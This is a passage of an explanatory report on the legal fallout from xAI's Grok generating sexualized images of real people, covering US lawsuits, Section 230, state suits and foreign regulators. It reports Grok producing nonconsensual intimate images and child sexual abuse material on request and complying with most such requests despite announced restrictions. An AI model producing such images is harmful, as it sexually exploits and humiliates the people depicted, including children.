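The victim's biggest difficulty is proving that the companies knew about the picture. No employee looked at most of the pictures before Grok posted them, and the companies would argue that knowing about misuse in general is not the same as knowing about a particular picture. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a case about aiding terrorism. The Court held that Twitter was not liable for an attack just because the company knew that the group responsible used its platform.

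A victim could reply that the companies were willfully blind. Courts can treat a defendant as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. X and xAI say they searched for violating images for 11 days before they blocked @Grok from making them. That shows they knew what kind of images Grok was producing, but a court might still require proof that they knew about the victim's own image.

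A plaintiff would have a much stronger case if she had already complained about a specific image. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X in California on 18 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she alleges that she reported sexualized images of herself around 2 January, and that X hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else. If so, X knew about those images and kept them online. The DEFIANCE Act would still not cover all of them, because some showed her in bikinis and lingerie.

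Durbin's statements would not settle the matter in court. X could quote his 2024 assurance to Lummis that technology platforms would face no liability, and a victim could quote his 2026 speech. Judges give little weight to one senator's remarks, especially when they contradict each other.

### Does Section 230 protect a picture the company's own model made?

Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided, so an online service loses its protection if it was responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

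Section 230 has exceptions for federal crimes and intellectual property, but none for the kind of civil suit the DEFIANCE Act would allow, and the bill does not add one. The bill also provides that it does not "impair, supersede, or limit" other federal law, which presumably includes Section 230.

So xAI's protection depends on whether it helped create the picture. The best-known test comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Under that test, a service loses protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content illegal, but not if it only gives users a neutral tool.

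xAI could argue that Grok is a neutral tool because it makes whatever edit people request, and most edits are legal. The abusive idea came from the user. A court might also worry about the consequences of ruling against xAI, since many websites use AI to translate, shorten or correct what their users write.

A victim can respond that xAI's model created the fake nudity, which is what makes a nudified photograph illegal. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar during the 2023 Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, saying that AI can generate content that goes beyond selecting or organizing other people's material. Ron Wyden, one of the senators who wrote to Apple and Google about Grok, co-wrote Section 230. He has said that it does not cover what a generative AI system produces, but neither his view nor Gorsuch's remark binds a court.

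The victim's argument seems stronger because the nudity doesn't exist until the model draws it. But apparently no court had decided the question for Grok's images by early December 2026.

X Corp. has a defense that xAI lacks, because it can argue that the user and xAI provided the picture. The two companies have the same owner, but courts usually treat related companies as separate. A victim could respond that X Corp. built Grok into its network and took part in publishing Grok's replies. That response would not work if a user made the picture in Grok's app and then uploaded it to X, because X Corp. would then be an ordinary host, and Section 230 would very probably protect it.

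Durbin spoke of suing X, but a victim would probably have a better chance against xAI.

### Suing over the product instead of the picture

Some plaintiffs try to avoid Section 230 by suing over Grok's design rather than the publication of a picture. In such a product-defect claim, the plaintiff argues that the company released an unreasonably dangerous product when a safer design was practical, and that the danger injured her. The alleged defect would be Grok's lack of an effective check against undressing real people. She could point out that ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every request in the Reuters trial, which suggests that a safer design was possible.

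The Ninth Circuit allowed a claim over an app's design in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Two boys and a young man had died in a car crash after one of them used a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed while they were driving fast. Section 230 did not block their parents' claim because it was about how Snap had designed the app, not about anything a user had posted. In August 2025 the same court let other plaintiffs sue X Corp. over the design of its system for reporting child sexual abuse material, but it held that Section 230 blocked several of their other claims.

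In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida held that a chatbot app could count as a product for claims about its design. The case was brought by a mother whose son had used the app before he killed himself.

A product-defect claim does not depend on the legal definition of an intimate image, so a woman could in principle sue even if Grok only put her in a bikini. She would not have to prove that xAI knew about her picture. The court would consider whether the company should have foreseen the misuse and designed the product to prevent it. Outside groups and xAI's own employees had warned about that misuse.

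But she would not get the DEFIANCE Act's fixed damages. She would have to prove an injury, and many states limit compensation for emotional harm without physical injury. xAI could argue that the user's deliberate abuse caused the harm. It could also argue that a complaint about Grok's design is really a complaint about its pictures, since nobody is injured until a picture exists.

Some courts have accepted similar objections. In *Doe v. Snap* (2023), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the dismissal of a suit claiming that Snapchat's design had helped a teacher abuse a student. The outcome of a case against xAI could therefore depend partly on whether a court in California or Texas hears it.

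### Ashley St. Clair's suit and the move to Texas

St. Clair sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January. Bloomberg Law reported that she accused the company of harassment. Her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, called Grok a public nuisance and a product that was not reasonably safe.

xAI had the case moved to federal court. The judge there refused to grant St. Clair an emergency order, but told xAI to explain why she should not get an injunction while the case continued. Mealey's, in *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026), reported that the judge also asked why the case should not go to Texas.

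The companies' terms of service led to a dispute over where St. Clair could sue. Since November 2024, X's terms have required users to bring any suit in northern Texas. xAI sued St. Clair there, claiming she had broken her contract by suing in New York. The case went to Judge Reed O'Connor, and in April St. Clair asked the court to dismiss it, calling it "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair*. xAI was still defending its suit in August.

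The New York judge decided to transfer St. Clair's own case to Texas. St. Clair asked the federal appeals court in New York to intervene, but the judge refused her request to pause the transfer in the meantime, finding that she had not shown her petition was likely to succeed (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images*, 2026). Eleven months after she sued, no known ruling had decided whether xAI was liable. The known rulings concerned where the case belonged and whether she could get emergency relief.

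Companies often require customers to sue near their headquarters, but X chose a Texas district that does not include its headquarters in Bastrop. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, called the choice "a form of judge shopping" in KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. O'Connor, one of the district's few federal judges in Fort Worth, has handled other cases involving Musk's companies and listed Tesla stock in his 2023 financial disclosure. X did not answer when KQED asked why it had chosen those courts.

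### The class actions in California

A class action lets a few people sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position, if a judge approves. That could suit Grok's victims, because many of their claims may be too small to justify the cost of separate lawsuits. But xAI could argue that the cases differ too much, since a judge might have to examine each person's consent, picture and injury separately.

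Four people are pursuing a proposed class action before Judge P. Casey Pitts in San José. A woman from South Carolina says she posted a fully clothed photo on 2 January and found Grok's altered version the next day. A plaintiff from Ohio counted at least six altered images in two days. A man from New Jersey found two after posting a shirtless photo. All three say they reported the images to X.

The fourth plaintiff says her father used Grok to make sexual images of her from pictures taken when she was a child. She learned of this in February, after police arrested him on charges related to CSAM. The images were not shared on X, so her claim depends much less than the others on what X did as a social network.

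xAI asked Pitts to send the case to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. It argued that the three X users had accepted its terms by clicking a "Got it" button on a notice and continuing to use their accounts, and that three other judges in the district had enforced the Texas clause. The plaintiffs' lawyers, from the firm Berger Montague, replied that xAI had produced no screenshots of the sign-up screens. They added that when the man from New Jersey joined in 2009, the terms did not bind users to later changes.

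Pitts refused both requests in late September, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. In a separate privacy case, another California ruling went against xAI because Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not display its terms conspicuously enough, Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reported. Neither decision helps St. Clair directly, but both show that courts do not always enforce the Texas clause. The clause should also matter less for people who never used X or Grok, because they did not agree to any terms.

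Pitts also let the plaintiffs remain anonymous. According to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*, the court considered their fear of harm and retaliation reasonable. The DEFIANCE Act would expressly authorize such orders, but victims can sometimes get them already.

Three teenagers from Tennessee filed another proposed class action in San José on 16 March. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) names two xAI companies as defendants, but not X Corp. According to Harrison Dupré, the abusers used yearbook and homecoming photos of one of the girls. The plaintiffs want damages and an order stopping Grok from producing such images. Their law firm, Lieff Cabraser, says in *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis* (2026) that xAI "knowingly designed, marketed, and profited from" the image generator, which makes its design central to the case.

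The suit later grew to include other victims. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) describes a Wyoming plaintiff's claim that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a photo of her at age 11. She alleges that he chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models. She also says that xAI sent only the original photo when it reported him, and that it did not answer when police asked for the generated images and his IP address.

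Unlike most bikini edits, the images she describes would be illegal under older laws against CSAM. If her account of xAI's report is accurate, the company also knew about at least some of the material. But the allegations are unproven, and no court had found xAI liable in any of these suits by early December.

Another proposed class action alleges that xAI trains Grok on abusive pictures that Grok itself has made, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If the plaintiffs could prove this, xAI would find it harder to call Grok a neutral tool. xAI has disclosed very little about its training data, so the plaintiffs would probably need internal documents, which a lawsuit can force a company to hand over.

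### xAI's attempt to make a user pay

In July, xAI sued one of its users over CSAM, relying on its terms of service, which require users to cover losses that their misuse causes the company. xAI wants the user to pay whatever it might owe his victims, some of whom are suing the company.

If those victims win, they can still collect from xAI despite the contract, which only lets the company try to recover the money from the user afterward. An individual user is unlikely to have enough. The suit may be more useful to xAI as support for its position that users are to blame.

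In its complaint, xAI listed "undressing or nudifying real persons" among the uses it forbids, a broader ban than the one on pornographic depictions that CNN quoted in January. xAI also said that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to NCMEC, leading to at least 244 arrests. These figures suggest that xAI acts against users, although NCMEC has complained that xAI's reports usually omit key details.

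### Actions by states and cities

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of xAI on 14 January and soon sent the company a cease-and-desist letter. In *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, the California Department of Justice cited state laws on nonconsensual sexual depictions, child sexual abuse material and unfair business practices, and gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing about the problem. California would have to go to court to enforce the letter, because it was not a court order.

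On 23 January, 35 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia wrote to xAI. The Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026) described the group as bipartisan. *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*, from the DC Attorney General, lists what they wanted xAI to explain:

- how it would stop Grok from making nonconsensual intimate images and CSAM;
- how it would remove those it had already made;
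- what it would do about the users responsible;
- how it would let all X users decide whether Grok could edit their content.

The last demand would have helped people whom Grok depicted in bikinis, because it applied whether or not an image showed nudity. The letter had no legal force, but it showed that many states were considering the issue.

Baltimore sued first, filing a case against xAI in March under consumer protection law. Virginia and Oregon, whose attorney general had signed the January letter, filed coordinated suits on 23 November. In *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk’s SpaceX over Grok’s sexual deepfakes*, Stanciuc (2026) called them the first state lawsuits against SpaceX over Grok. The defendants also include X and xAI.

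Both states rely on their consumer protection laws, according to *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* (Chen, 2026). They argue that the companies deceived the public by claiming to have strong safeguards and "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (The Record, 2026) reports that Virginia also alleges that Musk and his colleagues removed standard safeguards to attract users. Both states want civil penalties, the return of illegal profits and court orders against these practices.

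A deception claim mostly avoids the Section 230 problem because it concerns what the companies themselves said about Grok. The states have to prove that those statements were misleading, but they do not have to identify each victim or prove that a picture showed nudity. The January tests are useful evidence, since Grok complied with most of Reuters' requests even after X had announced its new restrictions. xAI could reply that it promised safeguards but did not promise that they would be perfect.

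The penalties would go to the states unless a court or settlement set aside money for victims. In the short term, an order requiring better safeguards might help more people than damages would, because it could apply to every Grok user in the state.

Minnesota has banned apps and websites that let people make nonconsensual sexualized images since 1 August, and it can fine the companies behind them $500,000 per violation, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it is unconstitutional. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it on 4 September, although the US Justice Department had supported xAI, as Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026) reported.

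The judge who refused an early request to block the law could still strike it down later. Mike Masnick, who runs Techdirt and is very critical of Grok's image editing, considers the ban far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. He argues that people should shun nudification apps, but that a badly written law lets Musk present himself as a defender of free speech.

### How the Take It Down Act applies to X

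Prosecutors could try to charge X under the Take It Down Act with knowingly publishing a digital forgery. Section 230 would not stop them, because it does not apply to federal crimes. They would still have to prove knowledge and, for an image of an adult, that the company intended or caused harm. No charges against xAI or X had become public by early December.

Second, the Take It Down Act has required X to remove reported images within 48 hours since 19 May. The duty applies no matter who posted the image, so it should cover images posted by the @Grok account. Hiding a picture only from the person who complained, as Al-Khatahtbeh says X did in January, would not be enough. However, the duty does not cover most bikini edits.

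Grok's own app and website may not have the same duty. That duty applies mainly to services that provide a forum for users' posts, and xAI could argue that a chatbot that returns pictures privately is not such a forum. The law may help a person shown in one of those pictures only after it reaches a site such as X.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation, but victims cannot sue under the Act if a platform ignores their requests. On 20 May, the day after the duty began, a news summary reported that the FTC had sent a dozen websites warning letters, which do not impose penalties, urging them to comply. No FTC case against X under the Act had become public by early December. This does not show that X was complying, because the public cannot see how many valid requests X receives or how quickly it answers them.

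### Bills aimed at AI companies

In 2025, before the Grok scandal, Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would create a more direct way to sue AI companies. It would classify AI systems as products and let people harmed by them bring product-liability claims in federal court. Hawley compared this to parents suing the maker of a defective toy car, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*.

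The AI LEAD Act would remove one of xAI's possible defenses, that Grok is a service and not a product. It would also help victims who cannot identify the person who requested an image, or who know that person has no money. It would put the cost on the company that can change the safeguards, whereas a successful DEFIANCE Act suit against one user would not change Grok.

A plaintiff would, however, have to prove that the design was defective and caused her injury, probably with expert witnesses and internal documents. Under the DEFIANCE Act, a victim suing a user could rely on the image, the user's request and her lack of consent. The two bills could therefore work together, with the DEFIANCE Act making it easier to sue individuals and the other bill doing the same for companies.

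Supporters of the AI LEAD Act see it partly as a response to Section 230. Adam Billen of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said that shielding social media companies had been a mistake and that the bill would keep Congress from repeating it with AI. But a new right to sue would not necessarily override Section 230. xAI could still argue that a claim about Grok's design was really about what a user had asked the chatbot to make.

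An earlier bill dealt with that problem more directly. In 2023 Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed removing Section 230 protection from claims involving generative AI. When Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent that December, Ted Cruz objected.

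## What governments outside the United States demanded of X

US law mostly relies on victims and states to take X and xAI to court after the harm is done. Several other countries put duties on the companies, and officials there can investigate without waiting for a lawsuit. Some of those officials could cut off Grok within days, while others could only make recommendations that X was free to refuse. As of early December 2026, no government outside the United States is known to have fined X or xAI over the images.

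### Blocking Grok

On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called nonconsensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights. Malaysia followed on 11 January. The Philippines blocked Grok on 16 January under its laws on child pornography and cybercrime. All three countries blocked the chatbot, not X as a whole.

None of the blocks lasted much more than three weeks. The Philippines lifted its block on 21 January, after xAI promised to remove tools that raised child safety concerns. Malaysia did the same on 23 January, after X said it had added safety measures, and Indonesia restored access on 1 February. Reuters' late-January test in the US and UK shows that X had not fixed Grok everywhere, though it doesn't prove that X broke its promises in Southeast Asia.

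X's first restrictions began on 8 January, before the blocks. The blocks may have contributed to the broader restrictions of 14 January, but by then the UK had also opened an investigation, the US Senate had passed the DEFIANCE Act, and California was announcing its own investigation, so the order of events does not show which of these led X to act.

X's restrictions are better evidence that foreign law mattered. One of its 14 January rules applied only in places where bikini pictures of real people are illegal. A company worried only about bad publicity would have had little reason to make the rule depend on local law. However, the rule failed when CBS News tested it in the UK.

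British officials could not have acted as fast as Indonesia's did. On 9 January the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said he had asked for "all options to be on the table", which raised the possibility of a ban on X. But Ofcom (2026), the UK's communications regulator, explained that it would have to ask a court to order internet providers to block a site, and could do so only in the most serious cases of ongoing violations.

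*Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee, described how hard this is in practice. Even an interim order takes about as much evidence as a full one. The site must also still be breaking the law, so a company can avoid an order by withdrawing the offending service, which it could easily bring back later. Griffiths suggested that Parliament could lower the threshold for interim orders, or let Ofcom itself require companies to act in urgent cases.

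### Online safety law

The UK's Online Safety Act requires social networks to assess the risk that users will see illegal content, including before any significant change to the service. Networks must also take proportionate steps to keep users from seeing intimate image abuse and CSAM, and remove such material quickly once they know about it. These duties concern X's systems, so Ofcom does not have to find each victim or each user who requested a picture.

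Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain what it was doing to protect British users. X limited @Grok's images to paying subscribers the night before that deadline. The deadline probably influenced the decision to some extent, though X was also under pressure from the press and the public. On 12 January, Ofcom opened a formal investigation. If it finds that X broke the law, it can require specific changes and fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

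The investigation does not cover Grok's separate app and website, where tests found the most serious remaining problems. Ofcom said on 3 February that it could not investigate how they created illegal images because the Act generally does not apply to pictures a chatbot makes for one user without searching the internet. The Act does cover pictures that users can share with one another on the service, as well as pornography, but for pornography it only requires age checks.

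In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok on X with their own accounts and devices, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom had not published the results by 14 October, when it last updated its case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). By then it had found that some account holders could see pornography on X without proving their age. X fixed this immediately after Ofcom raised it.

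X's fix for the flaw is the clearest example of a regulator causing a change at the company, but Ofcom said the flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Because X had fixed it, Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of the case to focus on illegal content. Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision, the step before any fine, and planned another update by the end of the year.

In May, X promised Ofcom that it would review reports of hate and terrorist content faster, and it met the agreed targets in its first quarterly report, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). X made no similar public commitment to Ofcom on sexual deepfakes.

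The European Commission, the EU's executive body, opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act. Bellissens (2026) explained in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* that the case depends on two articles of that law, which require X to assess and reduce the risks its service creates. The Commission said the risks from Grok "seem to have materialised", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* (2026).

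X seems to have a weak defense on risk assessment. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed assessed Grok. In one report, X called the spread of CSAM a "low risk item", and xAI had rated sexualized deepfakes similarly. Vergnolle also studied how Grok and X are connected and concluded that each version of Grok is either part of X or a related system that X should have assessed, though X could argue that Grok is a separate service.

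The Commission had not announced a decision by 3 December. An earlier case suggests how long results can take. The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025 for violations that predate the Grok scandal, and accepted X's proposed fixes only in July 2026, as Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reported.

Even a decision against X would leave much of the problem unsolved. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 46 women, about one in six female members, to deepfake pornography, although they found manipulated images still online for only eight. Most of the material was on small sites, often outside Europe, but the strictest EU duties apply only to the largest platforms. Shultz and colleagues also criticized the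 EU for setting no removal deadline, while the US and the UK now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours.

### Criminal law and bans on nudification tools

French ministers reported Grok's images to prosecutors on 2 January, calling them "manifestly illegal". On 3 February, the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit searched X's Paris offices with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. The prosecutors first investigated whether X manipulated its algorithms and extracted data fraudulently, and later expanded the investigation to include sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial.

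The prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to a hearing on 20 April. Musk did not attend, and the prosecutors said that absences would not stop the investigation. The investigation could lead to charges, but it did not require X to change Grok, and no change at X is known to have resulted from the search.

Police elsewhere looked into individual images. By 3 March, Irish police had 244 investigations related to Grok, about half of them concerning CSAM.

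The UK made it easier to prosecute the people who request images. Sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent was already illegal, even if AI had made it. Since 6 February, it has also been illegal to create or request one, so a user could break the law even if Grok refuses. Parliament had passed this offense in 2025, but the government had not brought it into force. On 12 January, the day Ofcom opened its investigation, the government announced that it would. As with the DEFIANCE Act, the scandal probably affected the timing of a law that had already been written.

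British law also covers more kinds of pictures than the DEFIANCE Act would. Its definition of an intimate image includes images of breasts, buttocks or genitals visible through transparent clothing or covered only by underwear. It is unclear whether the American bill covers transparent clothing. Even under the British definition, a defendant could still argue that a bikini is not underwear. Canadian legislators faced the same problem in April, when they amended a criminal bill to cover "nearly nude" images. They voted down a broader proposal that would have included images of people in transparent swimwear or covered in blood or bruises.

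The British government also announced in January that it planned to ban nudification apps, and the EU has since introduced its own ban. The European Parliament proposed it in March as an addition to a bill meant to simplify the EU's AI Act, and negotiators agreed on it in May. The Grok scandal probably prompted the addition, although nudification sites had been a problem for years.

The EU's ban on AI nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems made to create CSAM or nonconsensual intimate images, and systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent this (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives abuse detection as an example of such a measure. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide revenue (Faisal, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual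 Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*, 2026).

Of all these measures, the EU ban most directly requires a safeguard in the image generator itself, wherever people use it. Because xAI did not build Grok for nudification, its compliance will depend on whether its safeguards count as reasonable. xAI can point to the filters it has added since January, and a regulator can test whether they work. But the ban applies to images of intimate body parts or sexually explicit activity, so it probably excludes ordinary bikini edits, as the DEFIANCE Act would.

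It is too early to judge the effect of the EU's ban on AI nudification apps. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) found that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification sites, but only a day after the ban began. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reported that the European Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms.

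### Privacy law

Privacy regulators can investigate some things that Ofcom cannot. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, and privacy law applies to a company that processes it even if no one else sees the result. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office opened investigations of X and xAI on 3 February to examine whether they used people's data lawfully and built in safeguards against harmful edits.

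Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened a similar inquiry into X later that month under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It is looking at whether X had a legal basis for using the data, designed the product to protect privacy and assessed the risks beforehand. Neither regulator is known to have reached a decision by early December, and neither inquiry is known to have led to a change in Grok.

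People can also bring privacy claims themselves. In June, Jess Asato, a British member of Parliament, sued xAI for misuse of private information, alleging that people had used Grok to make sexualized images of her.

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada, Philippe Dufresne, had the weakest powers of these regulators but is the only one known to have finished an investigation. In June he found that X Corp. and xAI had violated Canadian privacy law, but he could neither fine them nor order changes, so the companies could refuse to suspend Grok Imagine.

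In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on investigation into Grok chatbot*, Dufresne (2026) said that the commitments the companies did make, including regular reports on their safeguards, were made in response to his office's recommendations. It is harder to credit him with the safeguards xAI added earlier in the year, since he was one of many officials pressing the company at the time. He asked Parliament for the power to impose fines and issue binding orders, and for a law requiring companies to assess privacy risks before high-risk activities.

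Japan's government had similarly little power. On 9 January it summoned representatives of X's Japanese subsidiary and gave them written questions. A week later, the minister responsible said X had not answered. The government threatened only "administrative guidance", which is not binding, and Japan's AI law has no penalties.

### The censorship objection

Musk responded to Starmer's remarks on 10 January by calling the British government "fascist" and saying it wanted "any excuse for censorship". Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the US House, called for sanctions against the UK if it banned X. Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the US administration on European regulators to enforce the Digital Services Act less strictly.

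Starmer answered that the images were unlawful. Ofcom replied that it "is not a censor" because it does not tell platforms which posts or accounts to remove. It judges whether a company has taken appropriate steps against content that is already illegal. Ofcom added that British law does not require X to restrict what people in other countries see, and that X could protect British users without such restrictions.

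This is a good answer to the charge that officials were choosing which opinions people could express. But a company facing a fine of 10% of its revenue may still delete lawful posts to be safe. The Electronic Frontier Foundation has made a similar objection to the American Take It Down Act.

The objection is strongest against blocking a whole service, because that also cuts off everyone who uses it lawfully. Ofcom accepts this and cites the effect on free expression as a reason it rarely seeks such orders. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines limited the harm by blocking only Grok and leaving X available, but people there still could not use Grok even for harmless purposes for days or weeks.

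The censorship objection is much weaker against a requirement that Grok refuse to undress real people. That rule would block such images, but a politician's critics could still write whatever they liked about him. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed, also requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images. American politicians who support that law can still object to Ofcom's wider powers or to a ban on X, but they cannot consistently call every duty to remove such images censorship.

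## Why the House has not voted

The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on 13 January 2026, but the House had still not voted on it by 2 December, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a page that tracks members' positions. The bill was "at the desk", as the 2024 version had been, waiting for Speaker Mike Johnson and other House leaders to schedule a vote. There was no sign in early December that they had.

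The House has two versions of the DEFIANCE Act. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's version has been in the House Judiciary Committee since May 2025, and Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chairs the committee, can block it by never holding a meeting on it. He cannot block the Senate's bill this way because it never went to his committee.

Johnson could bring up the Senate's bill under suspension of the rules, a procedure the House uses for bills with wide support. It allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments, and requires approval by two-thirds of the members voting. If the House passed the Senate's text unchanged, the bill would go straight to the president. But a Speaker usually wants the relevant committee chair, in this case Jordan, to agree first.

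### The campaign for a vote

On 22 January, Ocasio-Cortez and her Republican co-lead, Laurel Lee, held a news conference at the Capitol with the media personality Paris Hilton. Ocasio-Cortez urged Johnson to hold a vote "as quickly as possible" and described her talks with him as "positive and encouraging", according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates* (2026).

Hilton said that someone released an intimate video of her without her consent when she was 19, and that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her now exist. Francesca Mani, a 17-year-old from New Jersey, said that she became a victim at 14, and that school administrators told her no one could be held accountable because no law existed. Mollenkamp reported in *Paris Hilton joins House advocates behind deepfakes bill* that Lee was "very optimistic" that the Judiciary Committee would take up the bill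 soon and that the full House would then vote on it.

Several Republicans came, including Anna Paulina Luna, who had called for sanctions against the UK if it banned X. *AOC's bill to ban deepfake AI porn passed the Senate* reports that Nancy Mace of South Carolina had told Garcia she had just had to get a sexually explicit Grok image taken down. Mace blamed the person who wrote the request, not the technology. Republicans could therefore support the bill without criticizing Musk, especially since Lee was telling reporters it was "not a cause of action against a tech company". Durbin had said the opposite about X nine days earlier.

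OpenAI later endorsed the bill, sometime between mid-January and July 2026. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Announce First Artificial Intelligence Company Endorsement Of DEFIANCE Act* is undated, but it mentions the Senate's vote and quotes Lindsey Graham, the bill's lead Republican in the Senate, who died in July. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that nobody should have intimate images made or shared without their consent, "including images made with AI", and that the bill would hold people to account.

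The sponsors called OpenAI the first AI company to endorse the bill, although their own list of supporters includes Microsoft, which also sells AI products. OpenAI probably risked little by endorsing it. In their announcement, the sponsors describe the bill as creating a right to sue individuals. People have also used OpenAI's chatbot to make bikini deepfakes, so the company has an interest in a law that puts the responsibility on users. But the endorsement made it harder for a House member to argue that the bill would hurt the AI industry.

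By July the House version had nearly 60 cosponsors from both parties. Besides its two lead sponsors, the bill had nine original cosponsors, five Republicans and four Democrats.

Hilton returned to the Capitol on 17 November, two weeks after the midterm elections. She complained that the laws still weren't protecting people ten months after her earlier appearance there, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). Ocasio-Cortez spoke alongside her. Fight for the Future has been asking people to phone their representatives before the House leaves in December, and calls the remaining weeks the last chance to pass the bill without starting again.

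### What House leaders have said

Neither Johnson nor Jordan has publicly opposed the bill. In January Johnson told Garcia that he was "certainly in favor of it" and that "we've got to find the vote tally". House Republican leaders did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked for comment later that month (*Paris Hilton teams up with AOC*, 2026).

Wheeler's *Republicans Love This AOC-Led Bill, But They Don’t Want To Pass It* reports, citing Politico, that on 21 July Johnson again said he supported the bill but was unsure of its status in committee. Jordan told Politico the same week that the bill was "very important" and that "we're talking to Laurel about it". He acknowledged that the committee had no action planned, and he gave no timetable.

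These answers don't explain the delay. Johnson's is particularly weak because the Senate's bill was not in a committee, so he did not have to wait for one. Supporters disagree about whom to blame. In July Ocasio-Cortez told people to "ask Jim Jordan", and the Riverfront Times reported that she considered his committee the bottleneck. Fight for the Future says Johnson is the only obstacle. Jordan is responsible for the lack of progress on the House version, but Johnson could have acted without him by holding a vote on the Senate's bill.

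### Did Republicans want to deny Ocasio-Cortez a success?

Politico reported on 23 July, citing four unnamed people working closely on the bill, that Republican leaders were holding it back so that Ocasio-Cortez could not claim a major achievement before a possible run for president in 2028. One of the four said that leaders were "unwilling to give AOC a win". Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) gives the fullest account of Politico's report. Raw Story leans left and Wheeler's outlet, The Daily Wire, is conservative, but both repeated the same quotations, so the dispute is about whether the sources were right.

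People who work on a bill hear a lot about why it isn't moving, but they also want it to pass, and accusing the leadership of pettiness is one way to force a vote. In the quotations that Raw Story and Wheeler published, the sources say what they believe the leaders' motive is, but they don't describe a leader admitting it.

Lee came closest to supporting the claim on the record. She told Politico that she had "growing concern" about the delay and, apparently referring to Ocasio-Cortez's involvement, said "I do not think, on any level, that should be a barrier" to a vote. If that is what she meant, a Republican who deals with the leadership took the explanation seriously, though she did not say it was true.

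On 30 July, Ocasio-Cortez herself blamed the delay on political bias against her, saying abusers should not go free "because you just don't like a girl" (DeFrank, 2026, *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress*). That explanation helps her politically, so her statement adds little to Politico's report.

The timing only partly supports this explanation. Days before the report, a University of New Hampshire poll of the state's Democratic primary had put Ocasio-Cortez first with 22%, one point ahead of Pete Buttigieg. She had said she was not ruling out a run. That would have made a Republican leader more reluctant to hold a vote in July, but by then the bill had already gone six months without one.

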